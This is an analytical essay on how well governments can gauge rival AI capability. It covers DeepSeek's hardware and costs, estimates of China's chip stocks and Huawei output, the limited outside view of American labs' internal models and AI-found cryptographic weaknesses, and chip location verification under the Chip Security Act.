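DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, the model on which it built R1, at $5.576 million. Gregory Allen told the House science committee that this figure covered the final, successful pre-training run, at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. That is about 2.8 million chip-hours, or a little under two months on the 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips that DeepSeek said it had used. The figure excluded hundreds of earlier experiments, later fine-tuning and the cost of answering users' queries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought DeepSeek had probably spent closer to $1 billion in all, including its stock of chips.

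Outsiders could not check which chips DeepSeek had used. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) calculated that the company's methods could have produced the reported efficiency on 2,048 H800s, but could not confirm that the company had used them. Inferring the hardware from a finished model is difficult, and repeating the whole process would have been slow and expensive. The paper suggested looking at power consumption, materials and staffing instead.

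The size of one training run is also weak evidence of how many chips a company owns. Even at $40,000 each, roughly the price of a much newer Nvidia chip, 2,048 H800s would have cost only about $82 million. If CSET's estimate is anywhere near right, DeepSeek either had far more hardware or spent heavily on other things. The H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023. But OODA Loop's *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says* summarises what a senior American official told Reuters in June 2025, that DeepSeek had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Outsiders had no good way to determine how many chips DeepSeek held.

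### Whether anyone gave warning

Mint's *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* (2025) reports that Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said American intelligence had been "caught off guard". Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations also said they were surprised. Classified files might show otherwise. An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, mentions reports that some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024. If analysts wrote a warning, it apparently did not reach the people who needed it.

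The article lists public signs that analysts could have followed. In 2023 Chinese newspapers were already reporting on DeepSeek's ambition to build human-level AI and its 1,950-square-metre office. The city of Hangzhou was offering AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year in vouchers to buy compute. These are weak clues, since many Chinese start-ups have ambitious founders, large offices and help from a city government.

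DeepSeek's published research was a much better clue. Tim Fist told the House science committee that Washington's first reaction nevertheless relied only on DeepSeek's own account of what its models could do, because the government had nobody to analyse them quickly. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had also told officials it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. More satellites would not have helped the Americans, who could see much of DeepSeek's work but failed to interpret it, much as most British officials had misread Germany in 1933.

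The United States then tightened its restrictions, and later in 2025 loosened those on chips. The Cipher Brief reported that the Navy had told its members not to use DeepSeek's products. Some commentators took R1 as proof that export controls on chips were futile. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown told Fortune (2025) that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15%, and might need another year or two to have their full effect. In April 2025 the administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It allowed H20 sales again in July, and in December it approved sales of the much stronger H200.

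That chronology comes from *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), testimony to the Senate in favour of tighter controls. Feith also describes a loophole that apparently let Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia buy Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips. It opened after the administration stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule in May 2025 and lasted until the Commerce Department clarified the rules a year later. Feith asked Congress to find out what the subsidiaries had bought.

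### Which chips trained V4

In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably violating American export controls. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official thought the chips were in a data centre in Inner Mongolia and expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of them, but would not say how the government knew. In December 2025 the technology site The Information had reported, citing unnamed sources, that smugglers brought Blackwells to DeepSeek through third countries, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025).

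DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April, in a large version called Pro and a smaller one called Flash. Within hours, the Chinese technology company Huawei announced that Flash had been trained partly on its Ascend chips. The Reuters reporter Baptista noted that DeepSeek did not say whether it had used Nvidia chips. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had trained V4 on Ascends, but The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the company had not disclosed which processors it used. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical paper, describes testing one method of speeding up the model on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but this does not show which chips DeepSeek used for training.

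Part of the confusion comes from the word "training". In pre-training, a model learns from trillions of words and fragments of words, called tokens, which takes many chips working in step. Post-training then refines the model, and in much of it the model produces and grades large numbers of answers. This work is easier to spread over weaker machines. Huawei did not say which stage its chips had handled.

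*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) examines a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that this many chips could serve DeepSeek's users and handle much of its post-training, but finds no proof that DeepSeek used them for pre-training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports full post-training of V4 models on Huawei machines, so at least that stage is feasible on Huawei hardware.

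A rough calculation suggests that pre-training on Huawei chips would also have been possible. Training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter (an adjustable value that the model uses to process that token). V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives about 10²⁵ operations. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model of almost exactly this size on 50,000 Chinese chips, and Cunningham estimates that the run took 1.7 million chip-days. At that rate, 16,000 chips would need about three and a half months.

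According to the research group Epoch AI, however, DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for most of V4's pre-training and Huawei chips for some of the later work on Flash. If so, the American official and Huawei could both have been telling the truth. Each also had a reason to stress one part of the truth, since Huawei wants to sell chips and the administration was under pressure over smuggling.

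The answer matters for policy because if DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwells, stricter enforcement would slow the company down, but it would achieve much less if Ascends could have been used instead. There was little doubt about how good V4 was, because DeepSeek published the model and anyone could test it. The company judged that V4's reasoning was three to six months behind the best American models. Outsiders can measure an open model's capability only after its release, and they still have to guess at the hardware.

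### Adding up the chips

For China as a whole, analysts mostly count hardware. Because chips differ so much in power, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. For example, the approximately 1.5 million H20s that China legally bought amount to only 224,000 H100e. The unit is imperfect because the H20 has fast memory and may be better than an H100 at answering users' queries, though it is far worse for training.

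The most complete public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up four sources of supply through roughly the end of 2025.

| Source of compute | Middle estimate (H100e) | Range given (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' public accounts |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Indictments, press reports, simulation |
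| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Known projects, tender documents, simulation |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

A companion article worked backwards from the compute needed to train and run China's models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk says this number is probably right to within a factor of ten, but that it would be shocking if it were much more accurate than that.

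ChinaTalk presents its ranges as 90% confident, but it seems to have calculated the range for the total by adding the low ends together and the high ends together. That makes the range too wide if the errors in the four rows are independent, since they will rarely all fall in the same direction, but the width may be fair if the errors share a cause, such as a wrong conversion rate for several kinds of chip.

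An official Chinese figure allows a rough check of ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100e for chips inside China. A reader commenting on the article cited a government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop in one common number format and two in another, so the figure could mean either 1.6 million or 0.8 million H100e. The higher reading is close to ChinaTalk's estimate.

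The smuggling estimate depends heavily on what investigators happen to find. For 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS (2025) calls the data "patchy and likely unreliable". CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for that year. ChinaTalk raised its middle estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after an American indictment alleged a single scheme worth about $2.5 billion.

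Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. Documented cases alone come to nearly 300,000, so the low end is fairly secure. Trade records suggest that many more chips than that reached China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's raises the estimated stock inside China from 1.8 million to 2.0 million H100e.

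The largest item in ChinaTalk's table, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, is also one of the least certain. The companies rent them in Southeast Asia, Europe and the United States, often from American firms, so better spying on China would do little to improve the estimate. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute went to Chinese customers, and none would answer. Congress or the Commerce Department could require them to report this information, which they already have.

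### How many chips Huawei makes

In June 2025 the Commerce Department said that China would make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. McGuire, a former White House official, treats this as an estimate for Huawei in the December 2025 analysis *China's AI Chip Deficit*, and compares it with private estimates of 200,000 to 400,000. The analysis also tests a scenario in which Huawei made 800,000, an assumption McGuire calls "very aggressive". Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's 2025 production at 800,000. If that estimate is right, the official ceiling was too low by a factor of four.

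The likely cause was a stockpile. An AI chip needs one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing (an Ascend 910C has two), and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese factories could barely make. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies but would complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it was short of memory. According to Epoch AI, however, Chinese companies had stored more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before an American ban in December 2024, enough for one to two million Ascends. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had also illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. SemiAnalysis judged that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without those dies. Estimates based on factory capacity, which had been too high for Soviet missiles, were too low for Huawei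 because much of what it needed was already in warehouses.

Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, based on a separate estimate for each supply of memory: 750,000 with a slower kind of memory, 430,000 with what is left of the foreign stockpile and earlier smuggling, 240,000 with new Chinese memory and 80,000 with newly smuggled memory. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship the same total, but this is weaker confirmation than an independent figure would be, because Epoch AI took the 750,000 from another press report about Huawei's plans.

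Other forecasts use different units. Feith quotes the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, a newer Nvidia chip. By Epoch AI's figures, a B300 equals about 3.4 H100s, an Ascend 950 about 0.5 and an Ascend 910C about 0.77. The table uses these rates and counts all the 2025 chips as 910Cs, except for the 880,000, which is Epoch AI's own figure.

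| Estimate of Huawei's output | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Commerce Department | up to 200,000 | up to 150,000 |
| 2025, private figures in McGuire | 200,000–400,000 | 150,000–310,000 |
| 2025, Epoch AI | 800,000 | 610,000 |
| 2026, Institute for Progress | | 210,000–540,000 |
| 2026, McGuire, middle and high cases | 1 million and 2 million | 630,000 and 1.3 million |
| 2026, Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

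Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 23 million H100e in 2026. Every 2026 figure in the table is below 6% of that. Software widens the gap, because engineers get a smaller share of the theoretical speed from Huawei's chips than from Nvidia's.

### Looking for the buildings

A count of a country's chips does not show where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews how well outsiders could find them. It starts from Epoch AI's worldwide count of 20.2 million chips. That figure is probably in H100 equivalents (H100e) rather than physical devices, since ChinaTalk gives Epoch AI's world total as 20 million H100e.

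Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. It had matched only 15% of the total, about 3 million, to specific facilities. Its search for facilities covered only very large sites and used only public sources, so intelligence agencies have presumably located many more. Even so, it is much easier to find out who owns chips than where they are.

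Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100e. Smaller sites need only the kind of cooling that many ordinary buildings have. The limit is based on a single open study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. Four is a very small number of sites, and a government with better images might be able to find smaller data centres. A state could also try to hide a larger site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100e would be difficult, but do not rule it out.

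By the same conversion, the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek said it used for V3 would have drawn only about two megawatts. A satellite search at this level of reliability could easily have missed the cluster behind the model that wiped $589 billion off Nvidia's value. The 16,000 Huawei chips in the leaked transcript would draw about 23 megawatts by Cunningham's estimate, so a search should find them if DeepSeek keeps them in one place, though it would not show whether they were training a model or running one for customers.

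### Which errors would change a decision

Most of the errors in these counts would not change which country is ahead. China would have about 24% of the world's compute if its true total were at the top of ChinaTalk's range and 9% if it were at the bottom, instead of 14%. During the missile gap years, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead, whereas every serious estimate of chips clearly puts the United States ahead. A government that only feared being outproduced would therefore have no reason to attack.

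Estimates of how fast the gap was closing had more influence. According to Tom's Hardware, White House officials concluded before approving H200 exports in December 2025 that Huawei could make "a few million" Ascend 910Cs in 2026, although a recent report had put its target at 600,000. They had also raised their estimate of how quickly Huawei could expand, as Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei* reports, and thought that a large Huawei system performed about as well as a comparable Nvidia system. If Huawei was about to supply China anyway, blocking H200 sales would only make Nvidia lose its customers there.

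The estimate now looks much too high. Even three million 910Cs would equal only about 2.3 million H100e, a tenth of Nvidia's expected output, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 of them. This inflated view of Huawei helped persuade the United States to sell chips to China, unlike the fear of a missile gap, which had led it to build more weapons. The sales could have greatly increased China's computing power. McGuire considers a case in which Nvidia sells China three million H200s in 2026. An H200 is roughly equal to an H100 for training, so these sales would have exceeded ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power China owned or rented.

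David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Nvidia's chief executive also argued for the sale on the grounds that American chips would discourage Chinese companies from improving Huawei's. China had received no H200s by April 2026, so the sale has had little effect so far. American observers disagree about why. Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the chips in favour of its own, according to Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). McGuire had said that China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic. Feith thinks some Chinese officials may want to protect Huawei, while others hold out for Blackwells or already get better chips by other routes.

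A government that feared a secret crash programme would face a harder problem, because such a programme might need only a small part of China's stock. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Nvidia's best chips, about 170,000 H100e, could in theory pre-train a model like Kimi K3, one of China's strongest, in about five days. The gap between the low and high ends of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is 1.3 million H100e, almost eight times as much. The final run may use a fifth or less of the computing in such a project, so a real programme would also need chips for months of experiments. But it would still fit within the uncertainty in the count, so the government could not rule one out by pointing to China's small share of the total.

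Better algorithms could surprise a government even if it had counted every chip correctly. DeepSeek's V3 needed so little hardware that no estimate of China's total chip supply would have predicted it, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the compute needed for any given ability to keep falling. Devices that report a chip's location could narrow the smuggling estimates, and agreed inspections could show what a known data centre was being used for. But the United States would still need people who read Chinese research closely, or a source inside the company, to learn of a more efficient training method before its release.

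## What outsiders cannot see inside American AI companies

Chinese analysts have trouble judging how good the best American models are, whereas anyone could test DeepSeek's V4 and the argument was over which chips had trained it. The best American models are closed. Outsiders can query the ones on sale but cannot inspect their internals, and they cannot use the strongest models at all because the companies keep them for internal use.

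### What Beijing can learn

Beijing can read the same public sources as any other observer, and American politicians talk openly about their aims. Rendall and colleagues quote a congressional commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches human beings, and President Trump's remark "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

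Chinese companies may also be learning from the models themselves. In September 2026 American agencies accused six of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distillation (training a model on another model's answers) "at an industrial scale". Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, called such accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Outsiders can only distill a model they can question, so they cannot use this method on models that a company keeps internal.

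Even a model on sale may have abilities that ordinary customers don't see. OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would have access to the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

| Subject | What anyone can find out | What stays hidden without leaks or spies |
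|---|---|---|
| Released models | How they answer questions | Their inner workings and any restricted abilities |
| Training compute | Where large data centres are, and a few company statements | The compute behind most individual models |
| Internal models | Selected scores and some mathematical results | Their full abilities and how the company uses them |
| Government work | Some contracts and official speeches | Most of the tasks and results |

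Nobody outside Chinese intelligence knows how much of the information in the last column it has obtained. AI Frontiers described security at American laboratories as lax in 2025, but the companies have been tightening it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its models from theft. If these measures work, China will be able to see less of what happens inside the companies.

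### How far ahead the internal models are

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees doubted these could ever be released safely. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an internal model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Outsiders could infer from this public result that a very strong model existed, but not what else it could do.

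Ten days later, Anthropic published its pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. The Chinese technology site Synced reported the details within hours in *Anthropic Publishes Its Loss Curve in a Rare Move* (2026).

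Fable 5.2, the best Claude model on sale, scored 179.4 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. The company's internal models scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. Anyone who tested Fable 5.2 in early December was therefore measuring a level of capability that Anthropic's internal models had passed by September. The internal scores rose by about 3.5 points a month, so the 6.9-point gap between Fable 5.2 and the November model represents roughly two months of progress.

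Two months sounds less dramatic than "far more powerful", but a general index may hide a large jump in one dangerous skill. Beijing also has to take Anthropic's word for the scores. Loss is an even less reliable guide for outsiders because it doesn't reflect what a model learns in post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored lower on the index, at 137 compared with 149. According to Synced, Kaplan also warned that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. A company could do this to hide its progress.

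Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude were typically too high. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. ITHome notes in *Anthropic Says Most Claude Models This Year Used Under 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026) that companies usually keep these figures secret from competitors.

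This mistake could mislead a rival about why the United States is ahead. Chinese analysts can measure what a released Claude model does, but if they overestimate the compute Anthropic used to train it, they will underrate Anthropic's algorithms, and so underrate the part of the American lead that more chips would not close. By the rough calculation in the previous section, training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ operations, so some leading Claude models took less than ten times as much.

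Training runs of this size are also easy to miss. A cluster of 30,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. It would draw about 30 megawatts, which is enough for a satellite to find the building, but the building would not stand out among America's largest data centres.

### The encryption weaknesses

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models (Anthropic 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, the methods they had used and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat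 to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published two attacks found with Claude, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

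Most security researchers would recognise the December procedure as responsible disclosure. People who find a flaw usually tell whoever can repair it, such as the maker of the software, and keep the details private until the repair is ready. No maker can repair a weakness in the mathematics behind encryption, so everyone has to switch to different encryption. A government can press people to switch, and publishing the attack first would have helped criminals.

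The same steps could look much worse from Beijing. The National Security Agency (NSA), which called for an immediate switch on 2 December, protects American communications but also breaks foreign codes. Unless China had found the weaknesses itself, the NSA knew about them first, and it could benefit from that even if nobody can use them yet. In *US Government and Companies Speak Out on AI's Possible Effect on Encryption* (2026), Hu Dingkun of the state-run Science and Technology Daily reported the NSA's warning that attackers were already collecting encrypted messages to read later. The NSA could store Chinese messages for the same purpose, and new encryption would not protect those it had already recorded.

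The companies' reassurance covered only the American standards, and China is choosing its own. The technology site Phoenix Tech reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Speak Out Together Again* (2026) that 119 proposals for new Chinese algorithms had gone out for public comment by September 2026. Chinese cryptographers must work out for themselves whether any of these proposals share the weaknesses.

There is no public evidence that the NSA has exploited the discoveries. The warning is weak evidence of good intentions. It gave Chinese organisations a reason to change their encryption too, which an agency that cared only about spying would have avoided. But the United States could hardly have moved its own banks, suppliers and agencies to new encryption in secret, so it would have had to issue some warning even if the NSA also planned to use the weaknesses.

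American policy may soon give China more reason for suspicion. *Anthropic and OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (2026), from the Chinese trade site CBINEWS, cites a 6 December Reuters report that the NSA was considering requiring researchers to show it important AI-assisted cryptography findings first. CBINEWS adds that federal officials worry about foreigners obtaining such research. Even if the rule were made for that defensive reason, it would also give the NSA a regular head start on new findings.

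### What is known of Chinese views

China's public reaction in the first few days was muted. Xinhua, the state news agency, summarised the joint statement without comment in *US AI Companies Say They Will Speed Up Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). The Foreign Ministry does not appear to have responded by 8 December, and no Chinese official seems to have accused the United States of planning to use the discoveries for spying. Beijing has grounds to suspect this, but it is not known whether it does.

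The most revealing Chinese article was Hu's, which examined the wording of the American government's statements of 2 December. Hu noticed the plurals "companies" and "discoveries" and concluded that more than one company had found something, and that the undisclosed findings probably threatened current encryption more than the papers Anthropic had published on 30 November. By the time his article appeared, the joint statement had confirmed that more than one company was involved. Western experts were guessing too. Phoenix Tech quoted Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who said the companies should at least reveal which algorithms were affected and how badly.

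Chinese officials' earlier remarks about Western AI were mostly replies to criticism. In September the Foreign Ministry objected when Anthropic's chief executive urged Washington to curb China's AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). After Britain's cyber security agency warned in November about Chinese hacking with AI, Mao said that Britain was pouring the "new wine" of suppressing China's AI into the "old bottle" of cyberattacks, according to Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026). Such replies are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately think the United States wants from AI.

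There are a few hints of how American AI companies look from China. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported private Chinese fear of a closed model that China could not access. A 2025 study quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) found that Chinese military researchers writing about DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory whose AlphaGo program beat the best human Go players, "consistently drew connections" between its abilities and American state power. American officials have since encouraged this view. After the joint statement, the director of national intelligence said that cooperation between the companies and the government was essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026).

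### Promising not to use a lead

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. They are unsure whether such a lead is possible, but they worry that a rival fearing one might start a preventive war.

To be that afraid, the rival must believe that AI can make one country dominant, that the United States is on course to get there, and that it would then attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that Beijing puts these chances at 30%, 50% and 40%. Multiplied together, they give an overall risk of 6%. In the worked example near the start, a government that thought missing a threat was 20 times as harmful as a mistaken attack would strike if the risk were above about 4.8%. Lowering the chance that the United States would attack from 40% to 30% would bring the overall risk down to 4.5%, just below that threshold.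 But if Beijing were certain of the first two beliefs, the chance of an attack would have to fall below 4.8%. This is why Patell and Guest think reassurance is much easier while rivals remain uncertain.

It also means openness can backfire. If Anthropic's scores raised the second figure from 50% to 70%, Washington would have to bring the third below about 23% to keep Beijing under the threshold.

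The simplest form of reassurance is a public promise, which a government has some reason to keep because breaking it would damage its reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that this reason would be enough. An aggressive government could make the same promise, wait until it was dominant and then break it, so the penalty would have to outweigh everything it could gain by attacking. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, and other countries might no longer be strong enough to do so. Governments also change their minds. The United States left the Treaty on Open Skies 28 years after signing it, and a promise about AI made in 2026 would depend on future presidents to keep it.

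The paper therefore also considers "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make an attack very difficult or impossible even if a later government wanted one. These would be more convincing, but some depend on technology that does not exist. Nearer-term ideas include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide AI models, and changing how the government uses AI internally.

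The monitoring gap weakens both ideas. Anyone can read a published specification, but Chinese analysts cannot check whether internal models or models adapted for the armed forces follow it. Anthropic's six-week delay is a weak sign of restraint for the same reason. The delay presumably hurt the company, but outsiders would find it hard to distinguish from six weeks of secret training.

Washington could make a more convincing gesture with the encryption weaknesses by telling Chinese cryptographers which algorithms to replace, perhaps through the two governments' new dialogue on AI. It could also commit the companies to publishing the attacks on a fixed date. Once everyone knew what to replace, the NSA would lose most of its advantage in reading future messages, whatever a later president wanted. The agency would keep any messages it had already recorded, and publication would expose anyone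 who was slow to switch, including many Americans.

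## Location checks in exported chips

Chinese officials said little about the encryption weaknesses, but they had objected openly in 2025 when American lawmakers proposed requiring location checks in exported AI chips to stop smuggling to China. China's internet regulator responded by asking Nvidia whether its chips contained hidden ways to track them or shut them down.

### How a chip can prove where it is

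The most promising method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the chip replies quickly enough, it cannot be much farther from the server than Malaysia is.

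Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur queries a chip and receives its reply 10 milliseconds later. The signal has travelled both ways, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, or 1,500 if the owner has built a link that carries signals at the speed of light in a vacuum. The nearest Chinese cities, on the island of Hainan, are about 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip is not in China.

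A slow reply is harder to interpret, because the chip may be far away or the network congested. The test is therefore much better at clearing honest owners than at catching smugglers. A regulator who treated every slow reply as evidence of smuggling would get many false positives.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, puts the precision of such methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres. CSET thinks they can be precise to 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell nearby data centres apart. Satellite positioning is far more precise, but its signals may not reach a chip indoors, and equipment costing about $200 can fake them.

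IAPS estimates that a timing scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia would only have to update its chips' firmware (their built-in software), and fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide.

A determined state could still cheat. Private fibre carries signals faster than the ordinary internet, so a chip can seem closer than it is if the calculation assumes ordinary delays. A state that extracted a chip's secret key could have another machine in Malaysia respond in its place. Timing also can't show who is using a chip, so the chips that many Chinese companies rent abroad would pass every location check.

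A location check does not give anyone control over the chip. A kill switch would let an outsider disable it remotely, and a back door would give someone a hidden way around its security. A region lock falls between a location check and these two features, because it stops or slows a chip unless it is confirmed to be in a permitted place. IAPS treats region locking as a separate addition, which is technically correct, but a buyer in Shanghai would receive any of these features as firmware from an American company that the buyer cannot fully inspect.

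### The Chip Security Act

Members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025. According to the website Legis1, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require security mechanisms in exported AI chips, starting with location verification. Readers in Beijing could reasonably wonder what other mechanisms would follow.

Later versions were more flexible. In July, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed timed signals (pings) as one option alongside on-site audits and certification by an American company that controlled the chips. An August version, also published by the committee (2025), extended the deadline to a year.

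The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), though they never put it in writing.

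The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, while Legis1 gives a count of 42 to 0. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, so a smuggler who knew an audit was coming could move chips back before the auditors arrived.

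*The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, claims that the bill forbids kill switches. The clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the Act as requiring a kill switch or a region lock. It does not stop a company from installing one or a later Congress from requiring one.

By July 2026, Senate leaders planned to attach the bill and two others to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the plan on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the package on 4 December, but it has passed a defence bill every year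 for more than half a century. If the package became law, the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20, the company's chip for the Chinese market. Washington had let Nvidia resume sales of the chip about two weeks earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the regulator was concerned about "tracking and positioning". In its notice, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said that American experts considered remote shut-off technology mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either capability.

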